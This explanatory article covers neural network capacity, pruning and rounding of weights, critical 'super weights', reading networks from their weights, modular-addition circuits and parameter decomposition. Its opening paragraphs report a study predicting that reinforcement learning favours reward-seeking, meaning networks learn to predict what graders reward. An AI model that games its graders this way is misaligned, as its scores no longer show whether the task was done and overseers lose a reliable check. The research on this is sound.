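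Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a joint paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The mixture of tasks may be one source of pressure. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking more common, because following the grader's preferences is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. If a developer divides a fixed amount of training equally among 1,000 kinds of task, a trick that works in only one kind can be reinforced by only a thousandth of the training, while working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced by all of it. Developers vary the tasks to stop networks from learning narrow tricks, but that variety could also encourage reward-seeking.

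### Training compared with compiling

Training differs from compiling, which Karpathy compared it to. A compiler must preserve the meaning of its source code, as Tracr does with RASP programs. Gradient descent only adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, and the networks trained on random labels reached a loss as low as those trained on the correct labels.

Compilers face something like underspecification. The C language does not define what happens in certain operations, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. Two correct compilers can produce programs that behave differently when this happens, so C programmers try to avoid it. For a trained network, the training examples leave the answer unspecified for nearly every input it meets in use. Its answers to these inputs are far from arbitrary, as the 93.1 per cent agreement among McCoy's networks shows, but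 they depend partly on the starting weights and the order of the examples.

An engineer can fix the random numbers used in training so that each run produces the same weight file, but the network may still not compute the intended function. Repeating the worst of McCoy's 100 runs this way would produce a network that misjudges swapped sentences every time.

Compilers also reject many faulty programs with an error message, whereas a training loop runs normally on shuffled labels and finishes with a perfect training score. When someone does find a fault, the usual fix is to add examples on which the intended and learned functions differ, such as levels with the coin on the left or more pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped. Højmark and colleagues expect this to work less well against reward-seeking. Every new training example comes with a grader, and a network that correctly predicts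 what the grader rewards will score well on that example too.

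## Choosing how many weights to use and how precisely to store them

Before training starts, an engineer has to decide how many weights a network will have. Ordinary programming has no such step, because a program becomes as long as its instructions require. Nine parameters are enough for XOR, but language models have billions or trillions because language involves a huge number of separate facts and exceptions, and each weight holds only a few bits of information. Gradient descent also works more reliably when a network has more weights than its function requires.

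### Facts and exceptions

The short past-tense program needs one entry for each of about 180 irregular verbs. A language model has to handle similar exceptions in every subject people write about. No rule gives the year a person was born, so a model can state it correctly only if its weights store it.

Information theory provides a way to count such facts. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among n equally likely options takes log2(n) bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies for up to 20 million people and chose each person's details at random from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers. The details of one person therefore contain

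log2(67,200) + log2(200) + log2(300) + log2(100) + log2(263) = 16.04 + 7.64 + 8.23 + 6.64 + 8.04 ≈ 47 bits

They trained language models of many sizes on only these biographies. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the smallest number of bits it must have stored. The result was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, so one person's details took up about 23 parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the result was about 1 bit per parameter.

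Useless text in the training data sharply reduced the models' capacity. When the data contained seven parts junk to one part biographies, and each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful passages, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, raised this to half.

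Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much higher estimate of about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise every fact in the public database Wikidata. The estimates cover different facts and different amounts of training, but they differ so much that both are poor formulas for choosing a network's size.

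### How much one weight holds

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns and so can only be memorised. Each sequence had 64 tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. Each token was chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits and the whole sequence contained 704. The researchers measured memorisation by calculating how much a model's predictions would help to compress the sequences. A sequence would still take 704 bits to store using a model that had learned nothing, but almost none using a model that had memorised it perfectly.

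As Morris and colleagues added sequences, the total amount memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their method with random labels and a different family of transformers, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The hand-built network described earlier, which can store any labelling of CIFAR10's 50,000 pictures in 103,072 parameters, holds about 1.6. The figure depends on the network, the training and the kind of information, but all three are far below the 16 bits commonly used to store a weight.

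The language model with 67 million parameters that Bushnaq and colleagues studied provides a convenient example:

- 67 million × 16 bits = 1,072 million bits, or 134 MB of storage
- 67 million × 3.6 bits = 241 million bits, or 30 MB of memorised content

The second figure is how much a model of this size could memorise if it used all its capacity on random text. It doesn't show that the model contains 30 MB of its training text, because a model trained on ordinary text also uses its weights for grammar and other general patterns. It also doesn't show whether the weight file could be compressed to 30 MB, or which weights hold which facts.

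Limited capacity can help a network learn general patterns. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorise 28.8 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 520 tokens for each bit of capacity. In their experiments with ordinary text, models began to predict new text better once the training data exceeded the models' capacity. This may be because a model without room to store each passage separately has to use the same weights for what many passages have in common.

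### Room for training

Some functions need no stored facts at all, and networks still learn them more easily with spare weights. The Game of Life is a good example because its smallest networks are small enough to write out. With s as the weighted count of live cells used earlier, a cell will be alive at the next step if s is 5, 6 or 7. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, used a convolutional network with two ReLU units that look at a 3 by 3 patch, a third that combines them and a sigmoid output unit. One setting that works is

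h1 = relu(s − 6), h2 = relu(6 − s)

r = relu(2 − h1 − h2)

output = sigmoid(20r − 10)

The sum h1 + h2 is the distance between s and 6. For a cell that should be alive, this distance is 0 or 1, so r is 2 or 1 and the output is almost 1. For any other cell, r is 0 and the output is almost 0. The network has 25 parameters: 20 in the first layer, three in the second and two at the output.

Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of this minimal design on a million random boards each, and only three learned the rule. When they tripled the number of units in each hidden layer, more than half of the networks learned it. The minimal network was also very sensitive to small differences in its starting weights. When the researchers reversed the sign of one starting weight from a successful run, training failed about 20 per cent of the time.

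In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) studied how networks get stuck by training small networks to imitate other networks, so a perfect solution always existed. Sometimes a ReLU unit's threshold drifted beyond the range of the data, leaving the unit either always off or always on, in which case its output was just a straight line. In other cases, two units matched the same part of the target function and left another part unmatched. The risk of getting stuck depended on the target function as well as the network's size. Functions built from units that differed strongly from one another were usually the easiest to learn.

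Extra units also increase the number of correct solutions. In the XOR network, an engineer could add a copy of h2 and divide its output weight of −2 between the two units as −1 and −1, −1.2 and −0.8, or any other pair with the same sum. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues proved in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) that once a network is wide enough, adding width makes random starting weights more likely to be close to a perfect solution. Their wider networks also trained faster.

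In the most extreme case, the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. According to *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014), random weights in the earlier layers are then normally enough, and training only has to fit the output weights, which is easy. For the 60,000 digit images, the layer would need at least 60,000 units, and the network would probably memorise its examples.

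An engineer who knows something about the task can sometimes choose a better architecture instead of adding more weights. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, kept the minimal network but replaced ReLU in the hidden layers with other functions. With a function that squares its input, 15 of 16 networks learned the rule, compared with none of 16 with ReLU. Squaring suits this task because (s − 6)² is at most 1 in exactly the cases where the cell should be alive, so one squaring unit can replace two ReLU units.

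### The smallest adding network

A contest in early 2026 compared networks whose weights were set by hand with trained networks on the same task. Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked for the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy on 10,000 test pairs. The network had to produce the answer one token at a time, and the surrounding code could contain nothing specific to addition. The contest began with two trained networks built by AI coding tools, one with 6,080 parameters and the other with 1,644.

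By mid-April, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-set entry had 10. Both answered every test pair correctly. Papailiopoulos explains the gap by saying that hand-set weights don't have to be ones gradient descent can find. The trained entries shrank to about a hundredth of their original size as people found better ways to share weights and order the training examples. Several researchers had seen accuracy drop sharply in networks with fewer than about 800 parameters, but later trained entries were far smaller, so failed training runs at a given size don't prove that the size is too small.

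The count of 10 depends on the rules, which counted a number used in several places only once and left out the fixed numbers that mark each digit's position. Two of the other small hand-set entries, with 33 and 36 parameters, used 64-bit numbers, so they needed fewer weights partly because they stored each one more precisely.

### Removing and rounding weights

If training needs spare weights, an engineer might be able to delete some of them afterward. This is called pruning, and the simplest method sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) used this method to investigate why large networks train well. They trained a digit classifier with 266,000 weights, removed a fifth of them, reset the rest to their original starting values and trained again. They repeated this many times, removing a fifth of the remaining weights each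 time.

With 21 per cent of its weights left, the network reached its best point in training 38 per cent sooner than the full network. With 3.6 per cent left, it still did as well as the full network. When Frankle and Carbin gave the surviving connections new random starting values, the networks learned more slowly and lost accuracy after much less pruning. They called a small network with good starting values a winning ticket, and conjectured that large networks train well because they contain more possible winning tickets. Their method can't replace large networks in training, because finding a winning ticket requires training the full network first.

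Language models tolerate less pruning than these image classifiers. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a finding that engineers can remove 30 to 50 per cent of a pretrained transformer's weights without retraining, but performance collapses beyond a certain point. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) reports a similar range for removing whole layers and then retraining. In that study, the number of parameters left predicted the final loss better than the share removed, and results became much worse as the number left approached 1 billion.

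Rounding keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. A group of weights might share the values from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, so 0.33 becomes 0.3. Most units add up many weighted inputs, and the rounding errors partly cancel. For 768 inputs of size 1, errors of up to 0.05 each could total as much as 38, but if they are unrelated the total is typically about 0.8.

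A single large weight can make this scheme less accurate for the other weights in its group. If the group also contains a weight of 7, the step has to grow to 1 to cover it, and 0.33 rounds to zero. Engineers can avoid this by using smaller groups, cutting large weights down to a limit or storing a few weights separately at higher precision.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding their trained models to 8 bits lost no knowledge, even when the models were full. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Morris and colleagues mention that language models can keep much of their usefulness with fewer than 2 bits per weight. But a weight with four possible values can hold at most 2 bits, so a model that was close to full must lose some knowledge when rounded that far.

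### Single weights that matter

A few weights in some language models matter far more than the rest. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing one parameter, called a super weight, can multiply a model's perplexity by about a thousand and reduce its test scores to the level of guessing. In Llama-7B, the super weight is one of about 7 billion parameters and connects input 7003 to output 3968 in one matrix of an early layer. According to Apple's account of the work, removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, did little harm.

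The super weight produces an extremely large activation, which stays about the same size through the following layers, whatever the text. Its main effect is to lower the scores of very common words such as "the". Without it, the model gives these words much higher probabilities and gives more meaningful words lower ones.

Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the effect in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. They also set the two largest weights to zero in five other models, two of which are in the table.

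| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 super weights | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 super weights | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 super weights | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 super weight | 8.08 | too high to measure |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 super weights | 7.44 | too high to measure |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 largest weights | 12.21 | 12.21 |
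| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 largest weights | 9.51 | 9.51 |

The models in the last two rows could still have super weights, because the researchers chose the weights by size rather than by looking for unusually large activations, as Yu and colleagues had.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, searched for critical weights by scoring each one as its value times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w, so the loss changes by roughly −w times the slope. A large weight with a slope near zero gets a low score, as does a tiny weight with a steep slope. Removing about 1,500 weights chosen by this score, or one in two million, brought a Llama model with 3 billion parameters close to zero on most of their tests. Removing the same number chosen only by size or only by slope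 did much less damage. The slope is accurate only for small changes, so the score is better for choosing which weights to test than for predicting the effect of removing them.

Some designs seem to depend less on single weights than others. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) tested several mixture-of-experts models and found true super weights only in Qwen3-MoE. Wesel suspects that mixture-of-experts models are usually less vulnerable because their training spreads the work across many experts. However, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts can be critical.

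A language model can thus lose a third of its weights with little harm or fail after losing just one, depending on which weights they are. A weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, and an engineer has to run the network to find out which weights matter, whereas a programmer can usually tell from reading ordinary code that a tax rate matters more than the width of a margin.

### Choosing a size and precision

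Engineers usually start with an architecture that has worked for a similar task and train it at several sizes. They compare the loss on the training examples with the loss on held-out examples, and stop enlarging the network when the improvement no longer justifies the added size. If they know the exact function, as in the Game of Life, they can also try more random starts, a different fixed function or hand-set weights.

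Memory often sets the limit. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. For a fixed amount of memory, fewer bits per weight leave room for more weights. Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements suggest how much knowledge would fit into one gigabyte:

| Bits per weight | Weights in 1 GB | Knowledge per weight | Total knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
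| 16 | 0.5 billion | 2 bits | 1.0 billion bits |
| 8 | 1 billion | 2 bits | 2.0 billion bits |
| 4 | 2 billion | 0.7 bits | 1.4 billion bits |

By this measure, 8 bits is the best choice, and a 4-bit network still holds more than a 16-bit network of the same file size. The figures come from one method of rounding weights after training, and a better method could change the ranking.

Training at 16 bits or more and rounding afterward is usually safest. Gradient descent makes many tiny adjustments, and a coarse format would round them away. If the possible values are 0.1 apart, for instance, adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.3 rounds back to 0.3, no matter how many times training repeats the addition.

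A poor choice of size or precision tends to show in one of these ways:

| What the engineer sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| High loss even on the training examples, from every random start | Too few weights, or an unsuitable architecture | A wider network or a different fixed function |
| Some random starts succeed and others fail | Enough weights for the function, but too few for reliable training | More starts or a wider network |
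| Almost no loss on the training examples, but poor results on new ones | The network has memorised its examples | More examples, then a comparison with smaller networks |
| Fluent text but more wrong facts after rounding | Too few bits per weight | 8 bits instead of 4 |
| Repeated words or nonsense after rounding or pruning | Damage to critical weights | Higher precision for those weights |

Wrong facts are the easiest of these problems to miss, because the rounded model still writes well and its average score may hardly change. An engineer can check for them by asking the original and rounded models the same questions about rarely mentioned facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's result for facts that appear 100 times in training suggests that networks store such facts less efficiently even before rounding.

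## Reading a function from its weights

Anyone with a network's weight file and the matching code can compute its output for any input, but may not know how the network arrives at that output. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raised this problem for neuroscientists, who were collecting increasingly detailed measurements of brains. In an artificial network, researchers know every connection, the behaviour of every unit, the learning rule and all the training examples, but they still have to ask what it would mean to understand how the network computes its answers.

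### Lost variable names

Programmers face a similar problem when they have a compiled program but not its source code, because the compiled version usually lacks variable names. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, gives the example of the line y = x + 5, which is meaningless without knowing what x and y are. The programmer has to work out which pieces of memory belong together as one variable, and then what each variable represents. Someone studying a network has to do the same for its activations before the weights between them make sense.

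Memory is easier to divide up because computers handle it in whole bytes, and most bytes hold one thing. According to Olah, ReLU can have a similar effect in a network. It acts on each unit separately, which makes training more likely to give each unit its own meaning. But many units respond to several unrelated things, as if a programmer had packed bits of different variables into the same byte.

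Weights are worth reading because testing can't cover every input. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, the digit classifier could receive 2^784 images, or about 10^236. Its 26,506 parameters determine its answer to every one of them. Program code is also a short description of behaviour on a huge number of inputs, and people have reverse-engineered programs as large as operating systems. Olah expects networks to be at least as hard to reverse-engineer.

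Even tiny trained networks can be hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform algorithmic tasks. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the largest one that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. Language models translated a Breakout network with 20,486 parameters back into code, but that network followed a plan from the start.

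### Plotting the input layer

The weights connected to the inputs are the easiest to read, because people know what the inputs mean. The MIT researchers who introduced weight-space programming gave language models the weights of four small networks that play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 by 10 grid. Each cell has five inputs, with labels such as "agent", "moving objects" and "obstacles". That makes 500 inputs with 32 outgoing weights each, so 16,000 of each network's roughly 17,000 weights are in the first layer.

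Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read all four networks three times, without tools, and named the right game in all 12 cases. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than guessing, so they must have used the arrangement of the weights.

A person can get much of the same information from a few lines of code. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, calculates the overall strength of each input from its 32 outgoing weights:

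strength = √(w1² + w2² + … + w32²)

Plotting these strengths on the grid gives one heatmap for each label. In the "agent" heatmap for Breakout, the strong inputs form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. The strong inputs form a column in Pong's heatmap, a vertical band up the middle in Freeway's, and the corridors of the maze in Pac-Man's. Goedecke argues from this that a good human researcher could have done the task, and that only Astra's mental arithmetic was superhuman.

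The heatmaps look like the games because gradient descent changes a weight only when its input is active. If an object never appears in a cell, the weights from the corresponding input keep their small starting values. A heatmap therefore shows roughly where objects appeared during training, but not how the network responds to them.

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that weren't in the original experiment to test whether Astra could read more than the layout.

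| Game | What Astra recovered | What Astra missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole: the player walks to one of nine holes and hits a mole by choosing "no-op", the action that normally does nothing | The nine holes, the danger in some of them and the name of the game | That "no-op" hits the mole |
| Asteroid: the player falls towards a spaceship that patrols the bottom row and fires upwards | The goal on the bottom row, the moving hazards and the fact that "up" has no effect | That the spaceship fires the hazards |
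| Shooter: the player stays on the middle row and fires up or down at targets | The single row and, in one run of three, that "up" and "down" fire shots | That a missed shot wraps around the screen and can hit the player |

Astra was clearly reading the layout rather than guessing it from familiar games. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with much less training, had learned to use only six holes, and Astra identified those six even though it mistook the game for a treasure hunt. But the positions of the holes don't show which action hits a mole. That depends on weights further from the input.

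### Guessing from familiar datasets

The game networks came with labels for their inputs. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a harder task, with image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters and no names for the outputs. Claude worked out from one network's running averages of its activations that training had stopped after three updates. In PyTorch, a widely used software library, these averages start at a fixed value and normally move a tenth of the way towards the current value at each update, so 73 per cent of the starting value is left after three updates.

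Claude was much less reliable at working out what the numbers meant. In classifiers trained on CIFAR10, it noticed that the output weights divide the ten categories into two groups, vehicles and animals. Ahmed renumbered the outputs of one classifier, moving the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still found the two groups, but it misidentified every pair of categories it interpreted because it assumed the dataset's usual order. It also mistook all three networks trained on pictures of fast food for CIFAR10 classifiers, and thought that a network for satellite images recognised animals. Most of these results come from single runs, but the renumbering test shows that a reader can find a real pattern in the weights and still mislabel it by relying on memory of a familiar dataset.

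Another option is to train a network to read other networks' weights. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, produced 60,000 image classifiers, each recognising one of 1,000 categories. A transformer with 400 million parameters then learned to name the category from about 400,000 of a classifier's weights. With extra copies of the classifiers, in which Atkinson reordered the units without changing the function, the transformer was right 71.3 per cent of the time.

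Atkinson also moved units without moving their weights to match, which should ruin a classifier. The transformer's accuracy fell, but it stayed far above chance when Atkinson did this to a single layer. The transformer must therefore have relied partly on general statistics of the weights, which survive such damage, and not only on the function the weights compute. It was also about a thousand times larger than the set of weights it read, a ratio that would be impractical for reading a large language model.

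### Multiplying matrices

Reading further into a network means following signals through several layers. This is easy where no ReLU separates two matrices, because applying one after the other is the same as applying their product. Researchers use this shortcut to find out what an attention head does. An attention layer contains several heads, each carrying information between positions in its own way. A head's value matrix, V, selects information from the position the head reads, and its output matrix, O, turns that information into numbers to add at the current position.

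Suppose that a tiny model represents "red" as (1, 0), "blue" as (0, 1) and "green" as (−1, −1), and that one of its heads has these matrices:

```
V = |1  1|     O = |1  1|     O·V = |2  0|
    |1 -1|         |1 -1|           |0  2|
```

Neither V nor O looks like an instruction to copy, but their product simply doubles whatever the head reads. Suppose also that the model scores each possible next word by multiplying the result by that word's own two numbers. The head then changes the scores as follows:

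| Word the head reads | Added to "red" | Added to "blue" | Added to "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| blue | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| green | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The largest number in each row is on the diagonal, so reading a word makes the model more likely to repeat it. A similar product of the query and key matrices shows which positions the head will read. For the vocabulary of 50,277 words and fragments that Bushnaq and colleagues used, the copying table would have 2.5 billion entries, so researchers look for broad patterns such as a strong diagonal.

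Astra found copying heads in small language models by multiplying matrices this way, using Python for the arithmetic. Goworek and colleagues quote the MIT researchers as saying that the method came from work by Elhage and colleagues, which the researchers had never mentioned to Astra.

In a transformer with only attention layers, products like these let researchers describe the network's operations entirely in terms of its inputs and outputs, without interpreting the activations in between. Most transformers also have hidden layers with ReLU or a similar function. Multiplying the matrices before and after such a layer doesn't give their combined effect, because different inputs turn on different units.

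### Modular addition

Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers have explained in detail how a trained network with a hidden layer works. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 7 = 3. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 8 comes after 7, so it has to learn from examples how the numbers are related.

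In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found a network that solves the task with trigonometry. This solution, later called the clock algorithm, places each number a on a circle at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The hidden layer then multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers to add their angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

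sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

From these values, the network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One circle isn't enough, because close answers score almost as well. With p = 59 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.994. On a second circle with k = 15, the same wrong answer scores −0.03. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and 0.97 for the wrong one. The networks use several such circles.

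*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a second solution, which appears in transformers that attend equally to every position. These networks average the two points, so the result lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 and 1 + 2 both equal 3. The average of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of half past seven, and the average of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction. The averages of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on this line through the centre, like opposite pizza slices. The network only has to find the right line, whichever side of the centre the point is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU units can compute more easily than products because |z| = relu(z) + relu(−z).

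The pizza algorithm gives each answer the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor lets researchers tell the two algorithms apart. With k = 1 on the 12-hour clock, the clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both 7 + 8 and 5 + 10. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 7 + 8 but only 0.26 for 5 + 10. For 1 + 7, the two points are opposite each other and their average is at the centre of the circle, so the pizza algorithm gives every answer a score of zero and the network must use its other circles.

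Later work questioned whether the clock and pizza networks use two different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied whole groups of units in hundreds of networks and concluded that both designs use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) identifies it as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 together identify any number from 0 to 11. Similarly, with p = 59 and k = 15, a unit that responds to 20 also responds to 16 and 24, because the pattern repeats about every 59/15 = 3.93 numbers. Several groups of units with different spacings together identify the answer. Both networks work this way, but their units carry out different calculations,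 so whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is.

When researchers first described the pizza algorithm, they confirmed what the hidden layer computes by running it on every possible input, but they didn't explain how its weights do this, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out. The paper explains the layer as numerical integration, which calculates an area by adding up many narrow strips.

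*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) goes as far as giving a formula for the weights of one kind of network. The weight from the number n to hidden unit k is

cos(2πkn/p + φ)

where φ is an offset that depends on the unit and on whether n is the first or second number. With suitable offsets and a similar formula for the output weights, the network performs modular addition, and more units make it more accurate. The paper also provides evidence that gradient descent finds this same solution. A formula that generates the weights leaves little to explain, but researchers could recognise it only because they already knew the rule for modular addition.

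### Splitting matrices into parts

Nobody knows a formula for predicting text, so researchers need a way to divide a language model's weights without knowing in advance what each part should do. In parameter decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u1·v1ᵀ + u2·v2ᵀ + u3·v3ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix, which mathematicians form by multiplying every number in one list, u, by every number in another, v. Such a part looks for a single pattern in its input, v, and adds a single pattern to the output, u, in proportion to how much of v it finds. A small example has two parts:

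```
|3  1|   |2  2|   | 1 -1|
|1  3| = |2  2| + |-1  1|
```

The first part responds to the sum of the two inputs and the second to their difference. The second part contributes nothing when the inputs are equal, and the first contributes nothing when they are opposite, such as 1 and −1. Each of the four weights in the original matrix combines contributions from both parts, so looking at the weights one at a time wouldn't reveal the two parts.

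The same matrix can be split in other ways, such as by column, but then equal inputs would need both parts. The method looks for a split in which each input needs as few parts as possible.

To do this, it trains a second network to estimate each part's causal importance for every token in a text. The estimate is 1 if removing the part at that token would change the model's output and 0 if it wouldn't.

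A bad decomposition could pass a simple check that removes all the unimportant parts at once and compares the outputs. Suppose one part adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, even though the model uses both. A decomposition could even contain a separate part for every training text, designed to give the model's answer to that text. This would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works.

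Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, in which the output should stay nearly the same when each unimportant part is set to any strength between zero and full. Trying every combination of strengths would take too long, so they try random ones and also use gradient ascent, the reverse of gradient descent, to search for the combination that changes the output most. This search, called adversarial ablation, would expose the two cancelling parts by removing only one of them, and the lookup table by turning on parts that belong to other texts.

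Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried an earlier version of the method on a task whose solution they knew. A marker appears twice in a random sequence, once somewhere in the middle and once at the end, and a transformer with two attention layers has to repeat the symbol that followed the first marker. In the first layer, the position holding that symbol attends to the position before it and stores the information that the symbol follows a marker. In the second, the final marker's position attends to the position with this information and copies the symbol.

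The decomposition recovered both steps. Five of the six matrices examined needed only one part each. The matrix that carries the symbol to the end had 11, because it has to distinguish 128 possible symbols.

### Ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices of their 67-million-parameter language model. These matrices contain about 28 million weights, since the researchers left out the large table of words. The decomposition had room for 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000, and a typical token needed 205 of them. When the researchers increased the number of available parts eightfold in further runs, the number used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. It therefore seems to depend more on the model than on how many parts are available.

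Many of the parts have recognisable roles. In one attention layer, a part responds to forms of the verb "to be", another to the word "it" and another to words such as "and", "or" and "but". Most parts in that layer span several attention heads. For example, one pair makes several heads attend to the preceding tokens, and removing the pair's contribution stops them all from doing so. Multiplying matrices one head at a time would reveal only a fraction of this mechanism.

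The decomposition loses some of the model's ability, and how much depends on what happens to the parts it marks as unimportant. The last column of this table shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss as the decomposed model.

| Parts in the test | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
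| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A model 8 per cent of the way through its training already writes fairly normal text, so these parts account for much of what the model does, but they leave out a large share of what it learned later. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues mention that an earlier method reached 10 per cent when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4.

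Adversarial ablations do much more damage, measured here by KL divergence, which is zero if two models make identical predictions and has no upper limit. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320, by which point the predictions were practically unrelated to the original model's.

It's unclear how much this matters. A determined search can add up many tiny accidental effects that would never occur together in practice, so Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a good decomposition should only have to withstand the removals that someone studying or editing the model might make. But they don't know how much robustness is necessary before explanations of single sentences can be combined into an explanation of the whole model.

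One of their examples shows that a short explanation can mislead. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her", and six parts are enough to reproduce this. Two similar chains of parts reproduce "his" after "The prince lost". But when the researchers let an adversary vary the strengths of all the other parts, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six parts raise the score of "her" but don't counteract other parts that raise the scores of other words. A version that accounts for the adversary has 150 parts, and the researchers didn't try to understand all of them.

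Finding the parts also doesn't fully explain the computation. The researchers can diagram how strongly each part influences the others, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram alone. They would also need to know how the parts combine in the hidden units, where one part's effect can depend on which others are active.

### Larger models

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the amount by looking only for the parts that handle chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large remainder. They extracted the parts of a four-layer language model that process CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7 per cent of the computation that decomposing the whole model had taken.

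Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model with about 8 billion parameters. Their method links each part to one pattern in the model's activations. It also trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output, instead of judging them by the model's final predictions many layers later.

To measure whether the parts made sense, researchers showed a language model five pieces of text, four that activate one part and one that activates a different part. The model had to pick the odd one out, and guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

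| Model | Parts found by Cao and colleagues' method | Parts found by Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

These figures cover only one matrix in each model, so nobody has decomposed the whole of Qwen-3-8B in this way. Cao and colleagues also dropped the ablation tests and the requirement that the parts add up to the original matrix, because these had mixed or negative effects on their results. Their parts are easier to recognise, but it is less certain that the model computes with them.

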